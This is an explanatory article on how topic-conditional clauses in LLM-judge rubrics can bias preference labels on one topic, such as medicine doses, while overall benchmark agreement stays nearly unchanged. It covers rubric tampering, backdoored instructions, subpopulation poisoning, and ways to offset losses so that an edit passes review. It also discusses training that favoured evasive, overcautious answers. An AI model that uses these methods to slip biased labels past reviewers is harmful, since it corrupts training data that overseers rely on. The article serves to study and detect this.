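# Topic-conditional clauses in judge rubrics and targeted label bias

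## How rubrics produce training labels, and what a topic-conditional clause is

Large language models learn part of their behaviour from preference labels. A preference label records which of two responses to the same request is better. People once supplied nearly all of these labels, but a second language model, called the judge, now does much of the labelling. The judge compares the two responses by following a rubric, which is a written set of criteria and instructions. Rubrics are written in ordinary prose, and when someone notices a confusing case, they add a sentence to settle it.

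Some of the sentences added to a rubric apply to only one kind of request, such as questions about medicine or self-harm, and leave the instructions for everything else unchanged. Such a rule can be entirely correct, but it can also bias the labels on its topic while barely changing the usual quality check, which is an average over all topics. The person approving the edit then sees a reasonable rule and a good average score, and can easily miss the bias.

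### From a request to a trained model

The practice goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic that kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with a model's. A model wrote two responses to a prompt from a large set that people and models had written to provoke harmful answers. A separate "feedback model", the judge in present terms, then received the conversation, both responses and one written principle, laid out as a multiple-choice question with options A and B. One principle begins with "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" The team wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison.

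The label came from the probabilities the feedback model gave to A and B, so it could reflect a mild preference as well as a firm one. The team produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, and trained a preference model on the mixture. A preference model scores a single response, with higher scores for the kinds of response that tended to win comparisons. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant wrote responses, the preference model scored them, and training made the assistant more likely to write responses that scored well.

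At that last stage, the principles affect the assistant only through the labels, so changing a principle matters only to the extent that it changes which response wins.

More recent pipelines keep this order but shorten it. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, as the judge. They gave it one full rubric for every pair, and it returned a plain verdict for one response or the other. They then used the labels directly to train Gemma-2-2B-it and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the winning response more probable relative to the losing one and needs no separate preference model. Both trained models are small and this is a research set-up, so it is better evidence for the sequence of steps than for the scale at which companies run them.

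One rubric can be used for hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and for more than one purpose. *PReMISE* (2026), a study of how rubrics shape the judges that use them, lists benchmarks, data filtering and training among the places a single rubric flaw can spread.

### Agreement, and how an edit gets accepted

To find out whether a judge is any good, developers compare its labels with labels they already trust, usually human ones. These are the reference labels. Agreement is the share of response pairs on which the two match:

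agreement = (pairs where the judge's label equals the reference label) ÷ (all pairs in the set)

Ding and colleagues describe the usual workflow for changing a rubric. Somebody proposes a new wording, and the team runs the judge under the old and new rubrics on a benchmark, a fixed set of pairs with reference labels. The edit passes if agreement with those labels does not fall, or falls by no more than a small tolerance. The team then uses the judge with the new rubric on other data, the target domain, which usually has no reference labels and therefore needs a judge.

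That last step assumes that a judge which does well on the benchmark will do about as well elsewhere. The assumption is shaky even before anyone edits the rubric, because a judge's score depends on the mix of requests and can be quite different on another mix. With the human-written starting rubric, Ding and colleagues' judge matched the reference on 72.8% of pairs in one helpfulness benchmark and 61.9% in the paired target domain. In one of their harmlessness pairings, the judge did better on the target, matching the reference on 82.6% of pairs compared with 68.6% on the benchmark.

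The same study then searched for and found rewritten rubrics that pass the benchmark but lower agreement on the target domain. It rewrote whole rubrics and targeted whole datasets, so the effect of a single narrow clause must mostly be inferred from that work and from how the labelling works.

### The two parts of a clause

A topic-conditional clause is a rubric sentence that changes how the judge compares responses only when the request concerns certain content. It has a condition, which determines the requests it applies to, and a preference rule, which determines which responses to those requests the judge should prefer. In "For coding questions, prefer concise answers", the condition is "for coding questions". Without it, the rule would apply to every request. The condition must concern the request. A rule against insulting language does not count because it concerns the responses and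 applies whatever the user asked about.

Take a rubric with one general criterion: the better response is the more useful one, provided that it does not enable harm. Somebody proposes an addition:

> For questions about medicine doses, treat a referral to a pharmacist as a complete answer.

Everything before the comma is the condition, and everything after it is the preference rule. The response pairs whose requests meet the condition form the topic slice. The clause is a made-up example, but a careful colleague might well write one like it.

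Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. Response A gives the maximum on the packet, the hours to leave between doses, and a warning about who should take less. Response B explains that doses vary from person to person and suggests asking a pharmacist. Under the general criterion, A should win easily, because B contains nothing the user can act on tonight. Under the clause, B is complete by definition, so A loses most of its advantage. The proviso about harm still applies, and B looks safer because it names no dose, so the label may well go to B. Removing the penalty for omitting information is probably enough to produce this result on this topic, even though the clause doesn't rank caution above information.

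Whether this is a fault depends on the reference labels, not on the clause's wording. If the people who gave the reference labels also prefer the referral, as pharmacists who have seen many overdoses might, the clause brings the judge's labels closer to theirs and is a good edit. If they prefer the informative answer, the clause produces targeted label bias, which is a shift of labels in one direction, away from the reference, and mainly within one topic.

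### Conditional rules that are right

Reviewers can't reject every clause of this form, because serious work on model behaviour depends on them.

The 16 principles of Constitutional AI were mostly general. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI considered this too loose for a product, because a guideline to choose the less harmful response leaves the definition of harm to the model. They wrote a content policy that sorts requests into areas (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm in their example) and into categories within each area. A second policy assigns a type of response to each category. For some categories, the assistant should briefly apologize and say it can't help. For requests about methods of self-harm, it should apologize, acknowledge the person's emotional state and decline. For others, such as requests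 to classify a hateful text, it should do as the user asks.

In this example, the condition of the topic-conditional clause is the category, and its preference rule ranks responses as ideal, less good or unacceptable. A grader model answers yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it contains an apology or judgmental language, and the rules turn the answers into the ranking. The grader's output was used directly in the reward during reinforcement learning, without preference labels, but the rules would work the same way for producing labels. An unconditional rule probably could not produce suitable rankings for every category, because an apology that acknowledges the user's distress is right for a person in danger but out of place for a content moderator with a text to classify.

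Mu and colleagues also kept the sorting of requests separate from the grading of responses, which makes it possible to count how many requests a rule applies to. A judge with an ordinary rubric classifies the request and grades the response in one step. It leaves no record of whether it classified a request as "about medicine doses" unless it is prompted to.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains rules of the same form. The October 27, 2025 version has a section on legal, medical and financial matters (OpenAI, 2025). On those topics, the assistant should give information, leave definitive advice to a licensed professional, and add a concise disclaimer or recommend seeking qualified help. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a document written mainly for people, which the company trains towards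 and evaluates against. It is not a judge rubric, but a clause like this is the kind of text a rubric writer would carry over.

The examples attached to that section matter more than its wording. In one, a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. The compliant response explains the typical cause, mentions others, and describes when to see a doctor, while a flat diagnosis, "You have orthostatic hypotension", counts as a violation. In another, a user asks whether to buy a certain stock. A response that only disclaims being a licensed adviser and lists some general considerations is also a violation. The rule therefore faults both overconfident and near-empty answers. The medicine-dose clause covers some of the same ground, apparently out of the same concern, but it limits responses on only one side, so it treats as complete the kind of near-empty answer that OpenAI's examples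 mark as a failure.

There is a good argument for specific rules, and whoever wrote the dose clause could use it. OpenAI points out in its account of the Spec that the assistant rarely knows the user's full situation, and that specific guidance makes its behaviour more predictable across similar prompts. When a user asks about a medicine, the assistant does not know their weight, kidney function or other prescriptions. That is a reason to mention those things and suggest a pharmacist, but not to prefer a response that does only this over one that gives the dose along with the warnings.

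Edits like these are frequent and are often described as clarifications. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the Spec update of August 18, 2026 as adding "additional clarity" to the principles on relational interactions for teens, alongside other small changes. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* dates a larger revision to October 29, 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts, found a great many line edits, judged most of them improvements, and focused on what looked new and important. That is a sensible way to read a long list of changes, but it makes one mild sentence about one topic easy to miss.

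### Where a biased clause comes from

A clause that shifts labels away from the reference can have three quite different origins.

The first is deliberate tampering, in which someone with permission to edit the rubric adds a clause to shift the labels on a topic. The attacker whom Ding and colleagues model has only the rubric and small samples of labelled data, and cannot change the judge's parameters, the requests or the responses. The study is an experiment and does not document an attack on a working pipeline, but the access it assumes is not unusual. At OpenAI, for example, anyone can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of people have directly contributed wording, and a broad group from across the company approves the final text. That openness helps to catch errors, but it also means that a person who tampered with the text would not stand out for having edited it.

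Honest mistakes are better documented, at least for instructions to human labellers. In its earlier work, Anthropic told labellers simply to choose the more harmless response. Refusing to engage is harmless, and Bai and colleagues believe that the instruction probably produced a good deal of data favouring evasive answers. The instruction named no topic, but it skewed the labels for one kind of request because the team collected harmlessness data separately, on conversations in which workers tried to draw out harmful replies. For later comparison tests, the team told workers to prefer, among equally harmless responses, the one that engages and explains itself.

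Mu and colleagues report a narrower case, in which some labellers ranking responses about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is of no use to people in other countries. The researchers attribute such errors to instructions that left too much open. A topic-conditional clause is the natural fix, and the 2025 Model Spec has one that calls for crisis resources "ideally tailored to the user's location".

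The remaining origin is an automatic rubric optimizer, a program that proposes wordings, runs the judge under each of them, and keeps those that score well. *PReMISE* includes repair operations of this type, which edit a rubric and then re-evaluate the judge, and *Rubricon* (2026) covers automated generation and refinement of rubrics for both training and evaluation. Such a program could arrive at the dose clause if its sample of the judge's errors happened to include a few questions about medicines where the reference favoured the referral, perhaps because the other response had the dose wrong. A general sentence about referrals would correct all of these errors and raise the score slightly, so the program would keep it even though nobody had ever held the view it expresses.

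The origins can also mix. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, the model that rewrote the rubrics was instructed to improve them, but the researchers had reversed some of the labels in its examples without telling it. A person who wants to tamper with a rubric can therefore corrupt only the optimizer's input and leave the writing to the optimizer.

A clause's origin matters to a reviewer mostly because it determines what else the reviewer can check. A colleague who made an honest mistake can usually produce the case that prompted the edit, and the reviewer can compare it with its reference label. An optimizer can leave a log of the errors it was given, which the reviewer can check for reversed labels or a few odd examples. A tamperer can invent a convincing case, so the labels the judge assigns with the clause in the rubric are better evidence than the explanation for why the clause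 was added.

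## How one clause changes verdicts on one topic

To assign a label under the medicine-dose clause, the judge has to recognize that the request is about a dose, apply the referral rule to both responses, weigh the result against the rest of the rubric, and pick a winner. A mistake at any step changes the clause's effect. Some mistakes weaken or even reverse it, and others extend it to topics the clause's author never considered.

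### The steps behind a verdict

The judge has to decide what counts as a question about medicine doses. The paracetamol question plainly does. "Can I take two of these before my flight?" depends on what the user mentioned earlier, and a question about safe amounts of caffeine in pregnancy depends on whether caffeine is a medicine. If the judge misses an on-topic request, it compares the responses as if nobody had edited the rubric. It can also mistake an off-topic request for an on-topic one and apply the clause there.

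The judge then has to interpret the rule. Calling a referral "a complete answer" might mean only that the judge should not mark a response down for leaving out the dose. A response with the dose, the warnings and a referral should then still beat a bare referral, because it offers more. But the judge might also read the rule as describing the ideal answer, which would make anything beyond the referral surplus, or even a risk. Both readings fit the wording, and they can produce opposite labels.

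The rubric also doesn't specify how much the clause counts compared with the general criterion about usefulness and harm, so one judge might use it only to break near-ties while another lets it settle every dose question. The clause can also change how a judge applies the other criteria. Approval of referrals suggests that doses are dangerous, so the judge may apply the proviso about harm more strictly even though its wording is unchanged.

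Finally, the judge has to turn its comparison into a letter or a number, and it can output the wrong one even when its reasoning is correct.

These steps describe what the clause requires, and a judge need not work through them in order. There is some evidence that models do so for very simple rules. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave three open models rules such as "say 'dog' if the number is above 5 and 'cat' otherwise". They copied the model's internal activations, one layer at a time, from a run on one prompt into a run on another and checked whether the answer changed. In some prompts they swapped the two words, so that transferring the truth of the condition would produce a different answer from transferring the word. Activations from a band of middle layers transferred whether the condition was true, regardless of the source prompt's correct word, while those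 from later layers transferred the word itself. This pattern met the researchers' preset criterion in 17 of 18 combinations of model and language, and they attributed the exception to how they had selected the layer.

So these models seem to test the condition before choosing the answer. If judges work the same way, misreading the topic will affect every later step. But the condition "about medicine doses" has no exact boundary, unlike a test of whether a number is above 5, and a judge comparing two long responses has far more to do between testing the condition and giving its answer. The study also covered only combinations in which the model followed the rule at least 85% of the time, so it provides little evidence about how a model handles a condition it finds difficult.

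### How far a clause moves the margin

A small numerical model helps show how a clause flips verdicts. Its numbers are illustrative because Ding and colleagues did not measure the effect of adding a single sentence.

Suppose every pair in the topic slice contains a compliant response, which does what the user asked, and a cautious one, which holds back or refers the user elsewhere. Let d be the judge's margin for the cautious response over the compliant one, so the cautious response wins when d is above 0. Under the old rubric, let d follow a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. The cautious response then wins Φ(−0.5), or 31%, of pairs, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

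Now add a clause that raises d by the same amount c for every pair. The cautious response wins when d + c is above 0, so:

share won by the cautious response = Φ(c − 0.5)

flip rate = Φ(c − 0.5) − Φ(−0.5)

| Amount the clause adds (c) | Pairs won by the cautious response | Pairs that flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 19% |
| 1 | 69% | 38% |
| 2 | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 69% |

A pair flips only if the compliant response won by less than c without the clause, so the closest pairs flip first as c grows. If the compliant response won three pairs by 0.3, 1.4 and 2.6, a clause that adds 1 flips only the first pair, and one that adds 2 flips only the first two.

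A weak clause flips only pairs that were already fairly close, so a reviewer looking at individual flips could probably defend either label. The bias is visible only in the total, because all the close calls now go the same way. A strong clause also flips pairs that the compliant response had won comfortably, and those are much easier to recognize as mistakes.

The effect also depends on how much the margins vary. A clause that adds 1 flips 38% of pairs when the standard deviation is 1. With the same mean, it would flip 68% if the standard deviation were 0.5 and 20% if it were 2. The same clause can therefore change most labels when the responses are similar in quality, even if it changes few when they differ greatly. This is a realistic concern for training data because pipelines often take both responses from the same model, as Bai and colleagues did.

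The constant c is probably the least realistic part of the model. The dose clause has its full effect only when one response relies on a referral and the other doesn't. If both responses to the paracetamol question send the user to a pharmacist, the clause raises both scores and adds almost nothing to the margin. If neither does, the clause doesn't apply. Its real flip rate therefore depends on how many pairs in the data differ in this way. A broader rule, such as favoring the more careful response on medical questions, would change the margin in many more pairs.

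### When the judge misreads the topic

In the model so far, the judge recognizes every on-topic request. If it recognizes only 80% of them, the clause that adds 2 flips 80% of 62%, or about 50% of pairs in the slice. A clause that adds about 1.4 would produce the same flip rate with perfect recognition. The same flip rate can therefore come from a strong clause applied inconsistently or a weaker one applied every time. Only the strong clause, though, can flip pairs with larger score gaps.

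Mistakes in the other direction are easy to underestimate. Suppose that the topic makes up 2% of the data, and that the judge also applies the clause to 1% of all other requests. If the margins on those requests are distributed as they are on the topic, the flips come to:

on-topic flips = 0.02 × 0.80 × 0.62 ≈ 1.0% of all pairs

off-topic flips = 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.62 ≈ 0.6% of all pairs

In a run of 100,000 comparisons, that means about 1,000 flips on the topic and 600 elsewhere. The judge wrongly applies the clause to only one in a hundred other requests, but there are so many more of these that they account for nearly two in five flips. If the topic made up less than about 1.2% of the data, most flips would fall outside it.

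Assuming that margins are alike everywhere probably overstates the damage to distant topics. Two recipes for lentil soup rarely differ in caution, so a clause about referrals would rarely change the verdict between them, even if the judge misapplied it. A judge is more likely to confuse questions about medicine doses with questions on neighbouring topics, such as vitamin supplements, alcohol or a pet's tablets. These questions also tend to produce one cautious response and one compliant one, so most off-topic flips would probably occur on them.

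Research on prompt attacks gives some idea of how well models apply rules about one topic. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a customized assistant's instructions, which were written in ordinary language and hidden from its users, could include a rule that acts only on certain inputs. In the version closest to a topic-conditional clause, six models had to label short texts as positive or negative in sentiment, while a rule in the prompt required one fixed label for every text on a chosen topic. The researchers measured how often on-topic texts received that label. Since the texts were balanced between positive and negative, a rule with no effect would score about 50%.

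GPT-4 followed a rule about sports news on 100% of sports stories, whichever label the rule dictated. On other news, its accuracy was 98.0% or 98.3%, depending on the label, compared with 98.3% without the rule. Anyone who checked it only on other subjects would have found nothing wrong. Smaller models were less reliable. Given a rule about pet supply reviews, Mistral-7B gave the dictated label to 47.5% of them when the label was negative and 61.0% when it was positive, so the rule had little or no effect. GPT-4 gave the dictated label to 100% of the same reviews in both cases.

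The same experiment included a condition that models could not recognize well. One dataset consisted of text messages, some legitimate and some spam. When the rule covered spam, GPT-4 gave the dictated label to about 96% of spam messages. When it covered legitimate messages, the figures fell to 58.5% and 69.0%, and accuracy on the remaining messages was 86.5% and 78.5%, compared with 94.0% without any rule. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak result to the models' difficulty in telling legitimate messages from spam. GPT-4 may have made both errors in the arithmetic above, failing to apply the rule to some legitimate messages and applying it to some spam. Part of the lost accuracy may have another cause, though, because the remaining messages were all spam, which may be harder to label for sentiment.

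These rules were cruder than a rubric clause because they fixed the label regardless of what the text said, whereas the dose clause only gives one response an advantage. The models also had to name the topic before labelling the sentiment, which an ordinary judge does not do. So the experiment shows that a model can confine a rule to one topic, but not how much a milder rule would bias a comparison between two responses. The models are also old. The more capable models in the study generally followed the rules more closely, and if that trend has continued, current judges should recognize a plainly worded condition more often. That would weaken the clause's effect on other topics and strengthen it on the topic it names.

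Later work has also studied prompts that leave a model's behavior normal most of the time. *D-REX* (2025), a benchmark for detecting deceptive reasoning, includes system prompts that tell a model to pursue a hidden aim on certain subjects and act normally on everything else. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied coding assistants in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* and found that a model asked to audit instructions caught every explicit rule of the 2024 kind but missed many that were less openly worded.

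### When the judge follows the wording but not the meaning

A judge can identify the topic correctly and still misapply the rule. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely verdicts follow the meaning of a criterion. It used HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of medical conversations with criteria clinicians wrote separately for each one. The judge, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, read a conversation, one response and one criterion, and decided whether the response met it.

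In one experiment, the researchers kept the conversation and response fixed and had another model reverse the criterion, which should have reversed the verdict. The verdict reversed for only 16.8% of responses written by the model Gemma and 32.2% of those written by LLaMA. In nearly all the failures, the judge answered "not met" both times. This happened in 82.4% of all cases for Gemma and 64.7% for LLaMA.

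Some of those double refusals may have been correct. If a criterion requires the right dose and its reversal requires a wrong one, a response that gives no dose meets neither. The researchers inspected the reversed criteria by hand, but a reversed criterion can mean the opposite of the original without covering every case that fails the original.

Their other experiment avoids this problem by changing the response instead of the criterion. A model wrote one response to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it, and the judge assessed each separately. Across 493 pairs, the judge got both verdicts right in 37.7% of cases and both wrong in 17.8%. In the rest, it gave both responses the same verdict. Random guessing on each response would get both right 25% of the time and both wrong 25% of the time, so the judge did only slightly better than chance. A few of the responses may not have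 satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, although the researchers also checked those by hand.

The study also found that the wording of a criterion predicted the verdict well. The researchers trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, without the conversation or the response. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 80% to 88%, depending on which model had written the responses. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each verdict, because one verdict was much more common than the other. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure. Words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as unmet.

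Together with the reversal experiments, this suggests that a small judge may respond more readily to how a criterion sounds than to what it asks for. It doesn't prove that the wording caused the verdicts, because some criteria are harder to meet than others, and a classifier can learn which ones from their text. A weak judge may largely ignore a topic-conditional clause, which is a reason to expect a smaller effect than the margin model gives. Or it may react to the clause's tone, so that a sentence full of warnings makes it harsher on every response to the topic. If it were equally harsh on both responses in a pair, the label would not change, so findings about single responses carry over only partly to comparisons.

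Larger and newer judges can also apply a rule in reverse, at least occasionally. While preparing a study on editing rubrics where judges disagree, Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found a HealthBench criterion that a response passes only if it does not ask the user for more information. They wrote a test case in which the user says which desk has a printed document, then asks which desk to go to for it. The bad response only asks the user questions. Two of the five judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, passed it.

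Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave an explanation, which correctly noted that the response asks follow-up questions and should therefore fail. It then concluded that "the criteria is met (meaning it fails the rubric requirement)" and recorded a pass. GPT-6 Luna returned only a score, so the source of its error is unknown. This single artificial example can't establish an error rate, but it shows that a judge can interpret a negated rule correctly and still produce the opposite label.

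HealthBench's grading instructions, quoted in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, explain that some criteria describe faults, such as being too wordy, and that a good response should be marked as not meeting them. The designers evidently foresaw a related confusion and included examples, because "met" normally sounds like praise.

Renumbering a rubric's levels can also change a judge's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed the numbers but kept each level's description. They converted the new scores back to the original scale, measured how closely they agreed with the judge's earlier scores, and compared that with the agreement from repeating the run with the original rubric. Agreement was no higher with the renumbered rubric than with the repeat in any of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark,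 and the change affected every judge to some extent.

A clause about one topic can cause the same problem. "For medicine doses, do not penalize a response for leaving out the amount" is a negated rule, and a judge that inverts it would penalize the responses the author wanted to protect. Labels on the topic would then shift towards compliance, the opposite of what a reviewer would expect from reading the clause. If the judge inverts the rule only some of the time, flips in both directions would partly cancel out, and the average would understate how many labels had changed.

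### The same edit can help one judge and hurt another

Studies of ordinary, well-meant rubric edits show that the weight a judge gives to a clause is hard to predict from the text. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared human ratings with those of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B on student essays and on responses to written instructions. The human raters used the original rubrics. The models received either the originals or edited versions with extra context and three sample answers, one good, one middling and one poor. The researchers also varied whether a model assessed all the criteria in one request or each in a separate request.

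They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is based on how often two raters put pairs of items in the same order. It is 1 when the orders match completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. Tau applies to scores, so it is not interchangeable with the share of matching labels used for a pairwise judge.

For word choice in one set of essays, adding the context and samples raised GPT-4o's agreement with people from 0.452 to 0.554 but lowered Llama's from 0.547 to 0.507. The researchers found both changes statistically significant. Both models assessed the criteria separately before and after the edit, so the added text accounts for the difference. A team that had tested the edit only on GPT-4o would have had good reason to accept it, but would have got worse labels after switching to Llama.

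Combining the criteria had an even larger effect on the instruction task. GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.464 when it answered the yes-or-no questions about each response separately but only 0.167 when it answered them all at once. Llama's fell similarly, from 0.445 to 0.166. When the models answered the questions together, their answers leaned heavily towards "yes", so the assessment of one criterion seems to have affected the others. A judge with an ordinary rubric always reads the whole rubric at once. A new sentence about doses could therefore plausibly change how the judge applies the neighbouring criteria, and this might account for some of the sentence's effect.

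These edits show that a modest change of wording can noticeably shift a judge's ratings, and that the direction depends on the judge, although none of the edits was limited to one topic or designed to bias the ratings. In the margin model, c depends on both the clause and the judge. The same dose clause might add 2 with one judge and almost nothing with another, so a team that replaces its judge has to measure the clause's effect again even if the rubric hasn't changed.

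## Why overall agreement barely moves

In the margin model, a strong clause about medicine doses flipped 62% of the labels on its topic. A team that checks the edit on a benchmark may still see agreement change by about a point, or not at all, because agreement is averaged over every pair in the benchmark and most pairs have nothing to do with medicines.

### The change as a weighted sum

Let s be the share of benchmark pairs that fall in the topic slice. Let L be the agreement lost on those pairs when the team switches to the new rubric, and g the agreement gained on all the others. Overall agreement is the average of the two parts, weighted by their size, so:

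change in overall agreement = (1 − s)g − sL

L depends on which labels flip. If the judge can't declare a tie, a label has only two possible values, and every flip either turns a right label wrong or a wrong label right. Suppose the judge matched the reference on a share a of the topic slice under the old rubric. If a share r of those right labels flips, and a share w of the wrong ones, then:

L = a·r − (1 − a)·w

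L can never be larger than a, because the judge can't lose more correct labels than it had. If the topic makes up 2% of the benchmark and the judge was right on 75% of it, a clause that made all of those correct labels wrong would lower overall agreement by only 1.5 points. L can also be close to zero when many labels flip, if the flips correct about as many labels as they make wrong.

### The dose clause on 1,000 pairs

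Suppose a judge matches the reference on 730 of the 1,000 pairs in a benchmark, or 73.0%. Twenty of the pairs concern medicine doses. Under the old rubric, the judge picks the informative response in 14 of these and the referral in 6. It matches the reference on all 14 informative picks and on one of the 6 referrals, so agreement on the topic is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

The clause now flips 12 of the 14 informative wins to the referral, which is 60% of the slice and close to the figure from the margin model. All 12 labels were right before. No wrong label flips, so:

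L = 0.75 × (12 ÷ 15) − 0.25 × 0 = 0.60

change in overall agreement = 0.98 × 0 − 0.02 × 0.60 = −0.012

Overall agreement falls from 73.0% to 71.8%. On the topic, it falls from 75% to 15%.

The judge labelled the same 1,000 pairs both times, and a paired comparison would show that the fall isn't due to chance, because there were 12 flips, all for the worse. Someone who saw only the two totals could reasonably put the fall down to chance, because it is smaller than the standard error of a single agreement figure near 73% on 1,000 pairs, which is √(0.73 × 0.27 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.4 points.

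Some judges also flip more labels than this between identical runs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13–0.24% of its verdicts between such runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%. When Han and Kim repeated the original HealthBench rubric, the share of changed verdicts ranged from zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 8.6% for GPT-6 Luna. On 1,000 pairs, 5–10% is 50 to 100 flips. If each flip is as likely to raise agreement as to lower it, overall agreement will typically move by 0.7 to 1 point between runs, so a fall of 1.2 points would not look very strange. With a judge as steady as Haiku, 12 flips would be unusual, but only someone who counted flips would notice them.

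Whether the clause passes depends on how strict the acceptance rule is. Ding and colleagues' search kept a rubric only if its agreement on held-out benchmark pairs was at least as high as the original's. The dose clause, at 71.8%, would fail that test. With a noisy judge, however, the same rule would also reject nearly half of all edits that make no difference, so a team has good reason to allow some tolerance. With a tolerance of 1.5 points, the clause would pass.

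### Dilution

The rarer the topic, the less the clause changes overall agreement. In the table, L stays at 0.60 and g at zero, and only the topic's share of a random benchmark of 1,000 pairs varies.

| Topic's share of requests | On-topic pairs expected | Expected fall in overall agreement | Chance of no on-topic pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 6.0 points | practically 0 |
| 2% | 20 | 1.2 points | practically 0 |
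| 0.5% | 5 | 0.3 points | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.06 points | 37% |

In Han and Kim's experiment, an editor model rewrote the criteria on which five judges disagreed most. On HealthBench it edited 5 of 34 criteria, which covered 120 of the 799 evaluation units, or 15%. The pooled Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how far the judges agree with one another beyond chance, changed by −0.012, with a 95% interval from −0.031 to 0.007. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, the edits applied to every quality the judges scored, and alpha rose by 0.069.

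Suppose the HealthBench edits had worked just as well on the 15% they touched. The pooled figure would have risen by roughly 0.01, a fifth of the 0.05 that the researchers had fixed in advance as the smallest change worth calling an effect. To reach 0.05, alpha on the edited part would have had to rise by about 0.33. (Alpha is not a simple average, so these are rough figures.)

Han and Kim offer dilution as one reason the pooled statistic did not move. They also point to the HealthBench edits, which changed only wording and added no examples, and to physicians' limited agreement with each other on this benchmark. Their design can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't establish that there was a large effect within the 15%. Alpha also measures how well judges agree with each other, not with the reference. Agreement with physicians fell by 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was not significant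 after correction for nine tests. A clause about medicine doses would usually apply to far less than 15% of a general benchmark.

Averages hid poor results on small groups well before anyone used language models as judges. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied systems that nobody had tampered with and found differences in performance of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of cases. Overall scores can obscure such differences because larger subsets dominate the average.

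Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned the same arithmetic into a method of attack. Their attacker adds wrongly labelled examples of one kind to a classifier's training data. A filter function returns 1 for inputs of that kind and 0 for everything else, much like the condition of a topic-conditional clause. The researchers define target damage as the rise in the error rate where the filter returns 1, and collateral damage as the rise where it returns 0. Target damage plays the part of L and collateral damage the part of −g, so:

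rise in overall error = s × target damage + (1 − s) × collateral damage

This is the formula for agreement with its sign reversed. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, adding 126 points to a clean training set of 25,000 images produced a 74% error rate on the chosen subpopulation, while accuracy on other images stayed close to that of a clean model. In the simplest version of the attack, all the added points have the same wrong label, so the errors go in one direction, as they do with a one-sided clause.

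The attacker in that work has to get bad examples into the data, whereas a rubric editor writes one sentence and the judge mislabels the examples. The measurements also come from a trained classifier, so they show that accuracy can fall sharply for one group while the overall figure stays steady, but not how large L would be for a given clause. L probably varies a lot between topics. When Jagielski and colleagues added as many poisoned points to a table of income data as the subpopulation had members, the worst-hit subpopulation lost 46.7 points of accuracy, against 14.8 across the ten worst. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found a wide spread on the same data with stronger attacks.

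### Compensation

So far g has been zero, but most rubric revisions contain more than one sentence. Suppose the edit that adds the dose clause also tells the judge not to reward padding, and this second instruction corrects 12 more labels than it spoils among the other 980 pairs. Then g is 12 ÷ 980, or about 1.2 points, and overall agreement returns to exactly 73.0%. If the padding rule corrects a net 20 labels instead, overall agreement rises to 73.8%. The edit then passes the strict rule and looks like an improvement. It does improve agreement on the other 98% of the benchmark, but agreement on medicine doses is still 15%.

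If a clause lowers agreement by L on a topic that makes up a share s of the benchmark, overall agreement stays unchanged when agreement on the other items rises by sL ÷ (1 − s). The smaller the topic, the smaller the gain needed. For a topic that makes up 0.5% of the benchmark, with the same L, three corrected labels elsewhere are enough to offset the loss.

A team can easily hide a harmful change from itself by accident if it tests several changes together and judges them only by the combined result. Ding and colleagues mixed harmful and helpful changes on purpose. In the examples given to their rewriting model, the reversed labels all came from the target domain, while the benchmark errors it tried to correct were real. Correcting those errors could offset the damage from the reversed labels in the overall agreement score.

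Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define a negative flip as a case that the old system got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip as the reverse. They compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. Both reached 78.3% accuracy, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If the differences helped and hurt equally often, switching from one copy to the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of the images without changing overall accuracy. Even an upgrade from a much weaker classifier came with about 3% negative flips. Random variation spreads flips over many kinds of image, whereas a clause would concentrate them on one topic, but the effect on overall accuracy is the same.

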